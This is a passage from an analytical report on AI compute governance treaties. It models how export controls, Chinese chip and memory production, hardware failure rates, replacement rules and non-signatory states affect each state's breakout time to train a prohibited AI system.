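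The running example shows how large the substitution effect would have to be for a sale to help State A. If A refuses to sell the 500,000 chips and B's stock doubles every year, A loses its protection after about 3.3 years. Suppose instead that A sells them at signing, and B therefore invests less in its own factories. If B's stock then grows by 60% a year, A's protection lasts almost four years. If it grows by 90%, the protection lasts only 2.9 years. At about 77%, the protection lasts equally long under both policies.

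Refusing the sale is therefore the better policy for A over this period unless refusing raises B's annual growth from 77% or less to 100%. That is a large effect, and neither Chan nor Anthropic gives an estimate that settles whether the real effect is that large. Over a longer period, a smaller effect would make the refusal backfire. The answer also depends on how quickly Chinese factories can expand without the best foreign chipmaking equipment.

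### Export rules in an agreement

If an agreement does not cover export rules, either side can shift the balance without breaching it. The United States could approve the sale of another 500,000 chips to China or cut off a supply that China had counted on. China could lift its import limits and buy whatever American companies are allowed to sell.

Such a shift could also happen quickly. Both of the 2026 rules took effect on the day of publication, and American law lets BIS change its controls without notice or consultation. Repealing a rule leaves the legal authority behind it intact, as *Sovereign by necessity?* notes, so the next administration can bring the rule back. BIS can sometimes act without a rule. In 2026, a letter was enough to require a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person.

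China would be more exposed than the United States to changes in export controls. Washington can refuse a sale that would shorten China's breakout time, or halt deliveries. China cannot block a tightening of the controls, which would slow its growth and could look like bad faith even though the agreement allowed it.

Fixing the export control rules in the text of the agreement would prevent such surprises, but it would take away a tool that many in Washington value. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect America's lead in AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects bipartisan support to keep the controls going for the foreseeable future. China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that made today's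 restrictions permanent. A promise to loosen them would be easier for Beijing to accept, but it would weaken the United States' position in later negotiations.

That paper suggests a compromise called the Secure Chips Agreement, under which China could regain access to advanced chips if it gave verifiable assurances. Verifying them would be difficult. Export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, spot diversion through third countries and block access through the cloud, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

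A drafter who wants to stabilise the margin should therefore set the limit on chips that a state has received or can use remotely, and require each side to report them. A promise about licences would have revealed little about how many chips China had in 2026, when the United States approved 879,000 chips in six months but hardly any had reached China by July.

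## How domestic chip production moves the margin

A state that makes its own chips can keep adding to its stock when other countries stop selling to it. Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer. In a study of the company's plans up to 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but China's breakout time depends on how many chips China has, not on how many Nvidia makes.

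A year of Huawei's output would add 79% to China's known stock of 1.12 million H100-equivalents, or about 50% if the stock included the median estimate for smuggled chips. Other firms would add to this increase. Chan reports that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. In the running example, State B's stock doubles every year, which is probably a little fast for domestic production alone.

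### From wafer to working chip

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer, and other tools etch the pattern and deposit new material. The factory repeats this layer by layer, then cuts the wafer into logic dies, which do the chip's arithmetic. Another factory makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply the logic dies with data very quickly. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with dense wiring.

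The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China cannot buy them. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the finest layers several times, which is slower and causes more defects.

Defects matter more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI dies are larger. The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls exponentially with area:

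yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an illustration from Epoch, 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The yield would be 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025 and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch thinks the higher yield is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller.

A finished chip needs parts from every stage of production, so the scarcest part limits output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that Chinese memory would be enough for only about 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026, but that Huawei could make over 5 million if it had enough memory. In that situation, a second logic factory would not increase output, while a large enough delivery of memory would increase it more than sixteenfold.

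### Is memory or logic the bottleneck?

Epoch agrees with Patel and colleagues that memory is the main constraint. Chan instead thinks it is manufacturing advanced logic chips, as do Liang and Li (2026) in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker, and "7nm" is an industry label for a generation of manufacturing processes. Newer generations have smaller numbers.

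A rough calculation suggests that memory limits Chinese AI chip production more than logic dies do. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². At a 35% yield, about 50 work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s with two logic dies each. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used them all for Ascend 950s, it could make 18 million chips a year, equivalent to about 9 million H100s and ten times Huawei's actual output. Each chip needs four memory stacks, so those chips would need 72 million. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, to produce about 2 million.

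Most of SMIC's advanced wafers go to products other than AI chips, such as phone chips, which have smaller dies and make better business sense. A company that wants more wafers for AI chips may well find logic scarce. This scarcity would matter less in a breakout, because the government could order SMIC to stop making phone chips. A similar order to CXMT would not relieve a memory shortage, because CXMT lacks the necessary tools.

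### What China can make in late 2026

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Huawei phone chip and found that N+3 matches the density of TSMC's older N6 process without using EUV, but is more complex, less efficient and harder to control (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expects significant yield problems, though outsiders mostly have to infer the actual yields.

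Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on several sources of memory. Epoch's median estimate is that 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory common in phones and laptops. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs, which rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. The stockpile of foreign memory should run out this year.

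CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month will grow from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

Huawei cannot meet demand in China and has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). It has also brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). That version is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and another version in the third, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). A faster chip raises total computing power if it does more with each unit of memory, but launching it earlier does not increase the supply of memory.

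Epoch's H100-equivalents probably overstate how useful these chips would be in a breakout. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of its sister chip, the 950DT, and Huawei designed it for one stage of running finished models. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. If State B's chips reached 20% utilisation instead of 40%, its training run would take twice as long.

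Chinese AI companies are nonetheless using more domestic chips, although Epoch AI notes that they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek now plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If it is, the utilisation penalty may already be shrinking.

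Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Meanwhile, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

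The 7% figure compares two sites, not the two countries' totals, but it shows how much a Chinese breakout would depend on linking sites together. Horinger alone would need about 29 years to train the system in the running example, compared with about two years for Colossus 2.

### What equipment controls have done

The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make chips. Epoch expects these controls to keep SMIC at roughly the 5 nm level until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20%.

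The controls have been less effective at limiting volume. Patel and colleagues point out that some of ASML's DUV machines can make 7 nm-class chips and that China could still buy them in 2025. Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American rules six months late or not at all, and Chinese firms use the gap to order years' worth of tools. Samsung also shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, between the announcement of the HBM controls and their enforcement. A treaty that announced its limits on chips or tools well before they took effect would invite a similar rush.

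China is also trying to build its own machines. According to Chan, SMIC has begun testing a Chinese DUV machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines in production until after 2030.

Huawei plans to raise density by stacking logic dies, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. Most of the machines for bonding the dies fall outside the export controls, but stacking is much harder for AI chips. At the yields in Epoch's illustration, half of two-die phone stacks would work, compared with only about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies, even before counting bonding failures.

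### Forecasts, and how the earlier ones did

Forecasts of Chinese output differ mainly in what they assume about memory.

| Forecast | Year | Huawei's output | Assumption about memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 chips | Only Chinese HBM |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | Over 5 million chips | Enough HBM for all available logic |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100-equivalents) | Chinese, stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory |
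| Epoch AI | 2028 | Just under 1 million H100-equivalents | Only Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | About 11 million H100-equivalents | Ten times as much smuggled as Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | 12–18 million H100-equivalents | 18-fold growth in Chinese HBM wafers from the end of 2026 |

Epoch considers the smuggling scenario implausibly large and describes its 2030 figure as a rough calculation from optimistic assumptions.

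The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic about China's prospects, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, since a hundredfold increase from 880,000 H100-equivalents would be 88 million, close to what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The broader claim that Huawei will stay far behind Nvidia this decade has much better support.

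The forecasts from September 2025 have a mixed record. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch now estimates 800,000. Their forecast for chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 was also close to Epoch's estimate of 240,000. Epoch relies on some SemiAnalysis data, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the forecasts were accurate. But Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could not make even 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They mentioned slower memory as an alternative but judged it unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei used it in half of the year's chips.

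A forecaster can therefore measure the bottleneck correctly and still get the output wrong if the manufacturer redesigns the chip. A high estimate of B's output should assume at least one such substitution.

The pattern of growth also matters. If State B starts with 1 million H100-equivalents and adds another million every year, roughly Epoch's 2028 figure for Chinese HBM, State A would lose its protection after 8.6 years, assuming no algorithmic progress. If B's stock doubled every year, A would lose it after 3.3 years. If B instead adds a million a year for three years and then 15 million a year, the middle of Epoch's optimistic range for 2030, its breakout time after the first three years is 247 days and the margin is 127 days. The margin then falls to zero in less than five months.

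### Factories as breakout capacity

If an agreement freezes B's chip stock but leaves its factories standing, B's breakout time depends partly on chips that do not exist yet. The factories may be idle or making something else. SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 (文 2026, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*), so in practice a Chinese breakout would mean switching lines from other products. SMIC does this routinely, and its co-chief executive said it had shifted capacity that quarter to meet Chinese demand (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). China would also have little trouble doing without SMIC's phone chips, since Oppo and Xiaomi get theirs from TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues.

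The new chips take months to make and deploy. Epoch allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, and Cottier and Bye assume another four from sale to deployment. The total is nine months, or about 270 days, if a building with power is available. If not, construction could take much longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 to 42 months in the ten countries they studied, which did not include China. In some cases a finished building may already be available. At Horinger, one of the four AI buildings was complete but not yet operating in September.

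With this delay, B finishes its training run on the day T when

stock × (T − 30) + ½ × daily output × (T − 270)² = 868 million chip-days

The first term is the work of the existing chips, which start after 30 days of preparation. The second is the work of the new chips, which arrive at a steady rate from day 270. The total is 868 million chip-days, the work B's million chips would do in 868 days.

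| New output after restart (H100-equivalents a year) | B's breakout time (days) | Share of the work done by new chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 898 | 0% |
| 880,000 (Huawei in 2026) | 688 | 24% |
| 1.8 million (5,000 a day) | 610 | 33% |
| 9 million (all of SMIC's advanced lines, with enough memory) | 459 | 51% |
| 15 million (Epoch's optimistic 2030 range) | 422 | 55% |

The plant that makes 5,000 chips a day cut B's breakout time to about 430 days when its chips joined the run immediately. With a realistic delay before they join, the breakout time is 610 days.

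New chips would supply more of the computation than the existing stock only if the factories could make about 8.4 million H100-equivalents a year, more than eight times B's stock. That threshold is much lower for longer runs, because the contribution of new chips grows with the square of the time since they began to arrive. If the prohibited system took ten times as much computation, the plant that makes 5,000 H100-equivalents a day would supply 78% of it. If algorithmic progress cut the requirement to a third, B would finish in 319 days without the plant and 314 with it. An idle factory is therefore most dangerous when a breakout would take years, and it matters less as better algorithms shorten the run.

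The delay also protects A. If B needs 270 days to get its first new chip running and A needs 120 days to detect and stop a breakout, A can act before the factory makes any difference, as long as it notices the restart.

### What inspectors could see, and how early

Koopmanschap and Barten say that building a new advanced chip factory in secret is not feasible today because the factories are too large and complex. They think inspectors could follow every AI chip from fabrication to installation, and that states could halt production at any plant where inspectors couldn't do this. Expanding memory production on the scale of Epoch's 2030 scenario would also take years and be hard to miss.

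A factory's switch from phone chips to AI chips is much harder to see from outside, because the building, the machines and the number of wafers can all stay the same. Inspectors inside would notice quickly, since each chip design needs its own set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. They would then have roughly nine months before the new chips were running.

Tool purchases can give earlier warning. In September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM, so deliveries of that equipment would have signaled a coming jump in HBM output. Epoch tracks the Dutch firm Besi, a leading maker of machines for bonding dies. Chinese buyers' share of Besi's sales rose from roughly 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. Such signals will weaken as China buys more from its own toolmakers, one of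 which unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026.

Data centres are visible later in the process. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's power capacity by counting cooling units in satellite images, and treated moving fans and water vapour as signs that buildings were running. Their 90% interval for its computing capacity is still wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Large additions would be easier to detect than to measure accurately. At Horinger's efficiency, another million H100-equivalents would need about 2 gigawatts, as much as a dozen sites of its size.

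Parts in storage give much less warning. Before 2026, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and China collected about 13 million HBM stacks. The dies alone were enough for about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If State B had a stockpile of that size and could package and install everything within 120 days, its breakout time would fall from 898 days to 490, a bigger drop than restarting factories with Huawei's entire 2026 output would cause. Inspectors would need to count dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips.

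## How frozen chip stocks lose value

A frozen stock is the set of chips a state holds when an agreement stops or limits new additions. It shrinks over time, but it is easy to misjudge how fast, because people use "depreciation" to mean that chips break, that working chips lose value when faster ones come out, or that companies spread the cost of their chips over a fixed number of years in their accounts.

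If the agreement bans new chips, only breakage lengthens breakout times. A working H100 can do about as many operations per second in its eighth year as in its first, even if its owner has written it down to zero. If the agreement allows limited replacements, breakage determines how many new chips a state may bring in, and the speed gap between old and new chips determines how much computing power each one adds. If new chips are unrestricted, their arrival affects breakout time far more than breakage does. Depreciation schedules never change breakout time directly, but they give a rough idea of when companies plan to replace their hardware.

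### How often chips fail

The best-known failure figure comes from Meta's training log in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A 54-day run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of these, or about nine a year for every hundred chips. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports this as an annual failure rate of 9%. But Meta was counting interrupted jobs, not dead chips, as Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, and most memory errors go away after a software repair and a restart.

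Newer data from Meta show why interruptions are a misleading measure of dead servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 chips. If each one had meant a dead server, Meta would have lost 84% of its servers in a year. *Leto* (2026) cites two estimates of the share of failures that a restart on the same hardware can fix: 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 chips.

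Counts of chips that operators actually replaced are rare. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) gives one for Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois. Its operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4% and 0.8% a year. Six replacements are a small sample, and Delta's load was fairly light, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

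Larger studies count double-bit errors, which are memory faults that a chip can detect but not correct. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) found that 112 of 27,756 V100 chips on the Summit supercomputer, or 0.4%, had at least one between January 2020 and May 2022. The monthly number of errors did not rise as the chips aged. Zeoli puts Summit's utilisation at over 80%. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,693 newer chips on three supercomputers, using 259 to 388 days of logs from each. On each machine, fewer than 0.53% of the chips had a double-bit error.

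Chips failed much more often in Titan, an older supercomputer that ran for almost seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 chips, an average of about 3.5% a year. Operators often replaced the chip after such a failure, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) reports that far more of the failures occurred in an older batch of chips. A state whose frozen stock includes a bad batch could therefore lose chips much faster than its rival.

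Newer chips may also be less reliable in some ways. Cui and colleagues found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often on H100s as on A100s, probably because H100s have more memory, although other parts of the H100 were more reliable. According to *GPU Useful Life*, a set of research notes, the analyst Dylan Patel estimates that 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have to go back to the manufacturer. Most of these would be early failures that testing can catch, so if a freeze began soon after a large delivery, a state might lose many chips in the first year and few afterwards.

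For chips that get normal maintenance, a loss of about 1% a year fits most of the recent evidence. A loss of 9% a year is pessimistic but useful for showing what fast decay would do.

### Is five or six years a realistic life?

Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over six years, up from three in 2020, according to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025). Amazon raised its period to six years, then cut it back to five for some equipment in 2025. Meta lengthened its period for some servers to five and a half years that same year, Fortune (2025) reports.

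The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more realistic, and estimates that the largest companies will understate their costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replies that its customers assume four to six years because the chips stay useful to them for that long, according to the National Law Review. Some sceptics go further and say that heavily used chips physically last only one to three years, a claim that Shilov, in Tom's Hardware, attributes to an unnamed Google architect.

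The claim that chips physically last only three years looks wrong. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after it began offering them by Zeoli's count, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight years. In both cases the chips still worked. Google says some of its own eight-year-old chips run at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke. These are companies' statements about their own equipment, and they don't include how many chips failed along the way, but they are hard to reconcile with such a short life.

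Burry's economic argument is stronger. Epoch AI found that for five chip designs since the V100, the median time from release to last use in training the largest models was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why owners may retire chips that still work. A data centre has a limited supply of electricity, and a newer chip does more computing with each watt, so at some point it pays to replace the old one.

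Both sides can therefore be right. Rajgopal (2026) makes the related point in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a company's accounting can be wrong even if its old chips still work. Those chips still count in a breakout, however the company accounts for them.

A freeze would also remove the main reason to retire working chips, because there would be no better ones to replace them. Rental prices suggest that states would probably run their chips until they failed. One-year contracts for H100s fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, but rose 38% in five months when capacity ran short, according to Zeoli.

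Anyone who treats a fall in chip prices as an equal loss of computing power will badly overestimate breakout times. A100 rental prices have fallen by about 18% a year since 2020. If State A's computing power shrank at that rate, its breakout time after five years would be 615 days. With physical losses of 1% a year, it would be 258 days.

### Chips kept switched off

Hardly anything is known about how AI chips age in storage, and there appear to be no long-term studies. The nearest evidence comes from the Summit supercomputer, where Oles and colleagues found that heavier long-term use made a chip more likely to have memory errors later. This suggests chips last longer when switched off, but the benefit may be small, since Zhu and colleagues found no strong link between errors and utilisation. Repeatedly switching chips on and off could also do some harm, because, as Cui and colleagues note,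 heating and cooling can loosen connections.

Inspectors should count a rival's stored chips in full, because it is safest to assume they will all work. Suppose State A keeps half its 4 million chips in storage, where they don't decay, and loses 9% of the rest each year. After five years it has 3.2 million working chips and a breakout time of 297 days, compared with 378 days if all 4 million had been running.

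Old chips can also lose software support. In August 2025, eight years after the V100 launched, Nvidia dropped support for that generation of chips from the new version of its programming software. The older versions still work, but a state that brought such chips out of storage might have to do without newer tools.

### How decay changes breakout times

If a state loses the same share of its chips every year, the formula for its remaining stock is

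S(t) = S₀ × (1 − d)^t

Here S₀ is the stock at signing, d is the share lost each year and t is the number of years. With a 9% yearly loss, State A's 4 million chips fall to 4 million × 0.91⁵, or about 2.5 million, in five years. Its training run then takes 348 days instead of 217, and its breakout time rises from 247 days to 378.

| Yearly loss | A's stock after five years (millions) | A's breakout time (days) | B's breakout time (days) |
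|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 247 | 898 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 258 | 943 |
| 3.5% (Titan's average) | 3.3 | 289 | 1,067 |
| 9% | 2.5 | 378 | 1,421 |

Chips also fail during the training run, and the table doesn't include these failures. At a failure rate of 9% a year, they would add only 6 days to A's run at signing but 115 days to B's, because B's run is much longer.

Decay makes both states safer by lengthening both breakout times, but it is much too slow to offset algorithmic progress. If the required computation falls threefold in the first year, A's breakout time drops to 102 days without decay and 109 days with a 9% loss.

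Waiting for chips to wear out is also no substitute for scrapping them. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to let existing chips keep running, partly to make their agreement more acceptable and preserve the use of today's AI. With no new production, A's breakout time would take about 30 years to reach a decade at a 9% yearly loss, and about 280 years at 1%.

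### Why equal percentage losses are not neutral

If both states lose 9% of their chips a year and neither can make more, A always has four times as many as B. But suppose A has always imported its chips and can no longer get any, while B has the idle factory from the earlier example. After a 270-day delay, that factory adds 5,000 H100-equivalents a day.

With the factory, B's breakout time rises from 610 days at signing to 696 days after five years of decay, an increase of 14%. A's rises by 53% over the same period. Chips from the factory would do a third of B's training in a breakout that began at signing, and just over half in one that began five years later. After about 13 years, B could break out faster than A, even though A would still have four times as many chips.

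B would gain even more under an agreement that let each state replace lost chips with new ones from its own factories. B would stay at 1 million chips while A's stock kept shrinking, and after about 15 years the two stocks would be equal.

The United States and China could be in roughly these positions. The United States has far more chips but depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, while China can make slower chips at home. An American negotiator who accepted a freeze to lock in the present lead would be relying partly on Taiwan's factories to maintain it.

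The size of this problem depends on the failure rate. If chips fail at 1% a year instead of 9%, B takes more than a century to become the faster state. With failure rates like those on Delta, the existing stocks would dominate for as long as any agreement is likely to last, and the replacement rule would matter much more than decay.

### What different replacement rules would do

A replacement rule governs when a state may replace a worn-out chip and what it may replace it with. Suppose that all of A's chips are new H100s at signing, that 9% fail each year and that replacement chips are four times as fast. A fourfold speedup is not an extreme assumption, since Gulf News reports that Nvidia advertised its Rubin chips as 7.5 times as powerful as Blackwell, which came one generation after the H100.

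| Rule | Chips after five years (millions) | Computing capacity (million H100-equivalents) | A's breakout time (days) | A's margin (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.5 | 2.5 | 378 | 258 |
| One chip for one chip | 4.0 | 8.5 | 132 | 12 |
| Equal computing capacity | 2.9 | 4.0 | 247 | 127 |
| One chip for one chip, but only at age five | 2.5 | 10.0 | 117 | −3 |

Under the one-for-one rule, A always has 4 million chips, so an inspector who only counts chips sees no change. But after five years, 1.5 million of them are the faster kind, and A's computing capacity has more than doubled. B loses its protection during the seventh year. Even if only 1% of chips fail each year, A's capacity grows to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in five years and its breakout time falls to 219 days.

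The one-for-one rule also favours whichever state can get better chips. If B has to use domestic replacements that are half as fast as an H100, its capacity falls from 1 million to 0.81 million and its breakout time rises to 1,099 days. The rule would thus help A break out and slow B down, and export controls could widen the gap.

Replacing failed chips with equal computing capacity avoids this. When four H100s fail, A may install one new chip that is four times as fast. But capacity is hard to measure. Scher and colleagues count H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed alone, because they think other features such as memory matter less. A state could therefore gain somewhat by choosing replacements with more memory or faster connections. Newer chips also use less electricity for the same work, which could make a hidden cluster harder to find.

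A ban on replacements is the easiest rule to check and the only one that lengthens breakout times. But it also takes away computing that both sides may want for permitted uses and, as the factory example shows, favors the state that could restart production fastest.

An age rule lets a state replace a chip only once the chip has reached a certain age, much as naval treaties between the world wars did for battleships. Inspectors can check a chip's age from its production records, which is easier than deciding whether it has actually failed. In the example, though, A replaces no chips for five years and then replaces all its surviving chips at once. Its breakout time falls from 378 days to 117 as soon as the new chips are running.

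The chips in real stocks are unevenly spread across ages. Zeoli calculates that when a stock has been growing by 50% a year, 61% of its chips are two years old or younger. Under a five-year rule, all of those chips would become replaceable between the third and fifth years of the agreement. A drafter could limit how many chips a state may replace each year, or combine the age rule with a requirement of equal computing capacity.

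The choice of age matters too. Most chips would still be working after five or six years, the lifespan companies use in their accounts, so a rule set at that age would in effect be a schedule for upgrades.

### Spare parts and false failure reports

How fast a chip stock decays depends partly on who can repair it. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed the vendor's help. If 2% of State A's chips failed every month and nobody could repair them, A would have 1.2 million chips left after five years and a breakout time of 759 days. A supplier could therefore weaken a state considerably by withholding parts.

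Many of the necessary parts are ordinary computer equipment. In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, solid-state drives and network switches or cables together caused almost 10% of the interruptions. An agreement that restricted all such parts would be inconvenient to enforce and would affect many computers that aren't used for AI. If it restricted only the chips, a state could keep most of its stock working.

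Operators also need spare chips to keep large jobs running. Cui and colleagues estimate that keeping a job available 99.9% of the time on a system like Delta would take 5% more capacity than the job uses. For State A, 5% would be 200,000 chips. If the agreement didn't count them, they would shorten A's breakout time by ten days, so it makes sense to count spares like any other chips.

False failure reports are a bigger risk. Suppose 1% of A's chips fail each year, but A reports 9%, receives a replacement of the same speed for each, and secretly keeps the working chips it reported as failed. A then gains about 320,000 chips a year. After five years it has 5.6 million chips instead of 4 million, its breakout time is 185 days, and its margin has fallen from 127 days to 65.

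Inspectors could compare reported failures with those at similar sites, but a high rate would not prove cheating. Zhu and colleagues found that rates of double-bit errors differed more than a thousandfold across three supercomputers with similar chips. The share of chips with any such error was low on all three, so a high share would be a better warning sign than a high number of errors.

Finding out what went wrong can also take time. At Meta, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers, and some investigations took days. Operators keep useful records. On Summit, Oles and colleagues could follow individual chips by serial number even when staff moved them between servers. But a state that wanted to cheat could alter its own logs.

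Physical access would help more. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet. Inspectors could require a state to hand over the old chip, then check its identity and destroy it before releasing a new one. They would not need to know whether the chip had failed, because a state that falsely reported a failure would lose a working chip.

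Under a one-for-one rule, the state could still benefit from the lie because it would trade an old chip for a faster one. If replacements had to match the original computing capacity, it would gain little beyond a newer chip that uses less electricity.

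## How states outside a bilateral agreement change the calculation

A freeze binds only the states that accept it. Suppose States A and B both honor a freeze on new chips, and algorithms don't improve. Their margins stay at 127 and 778 days. State C, which has not joined the agreement, starts with 200,000 H100-equivalents and doubles its stock every year. A and B both become weaker relative to C, so each may come to want looser limits even though they trust each other as much as before.

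C can't breach an agreement it never signed, so its breakout time here is the time between deciding to build the prohibited system and having it. The table keeps the earlier assumptions, including 120 days for A or B to detect and stop the attempt.

| Years after signing | C's stock (million H100-equivalents) | C's breakout time (days) | C's margin (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 4,370 | 4,250 |
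| 1 | 0.4 | 2,200 | 2,080 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1,115 | 995 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 573 | 453 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 301 | 181 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 166 | 46 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 98 | −22 |

The shortest breakout time the parties accepted at signing was A's 247 days. C's breakout time drops below that after 4.3 years, when its stock passes A's 4 million. A and B lose their protection against C after 5.6 years.

The 120-day estimate could be too high or too low. Two great powers acting together might stop a smaller state faster than they could stop each other. But they would have no inspectors in C, and C's training runs would be legal there, so it would be harder to tell when a dangerous run had begun. If A and B needed 240 days, they would lose their protection after 4.4 years.

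C may also not keep doubling its chips every year for six years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI computing will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. If C's yearly growth slowed in steps from 2-fold to 1.25-fold over the first five years and then stayed there, C would need about eight years to reach 4 million chips. But a freeze could speed up C's growth again. The same forecast puts the United States and China's combined share of the world's computing at roughly 85% in 2031. If both stopped buying chips and the factories kept running, manufacturers would have most of their output to sell to everyone else.

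Raising the caps to keep up with C would defeat the purpose of the agreement. If A and B both matched C's stock, each would have 12.8 million chips in year six and could break out in 98 days, too fast for the other to respond. To stay safe from each other, they have to keep their caps below about 9.6 million chips, whatever C does.

Algorithmic progress makes the conflict worse. If the required computation falls by two-thirds each year, A would have to scrap two-thirds of its chips every year to keep its breakout time at 247 days, and would have fewer chips than C after about 20 months.

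### Which states could matter

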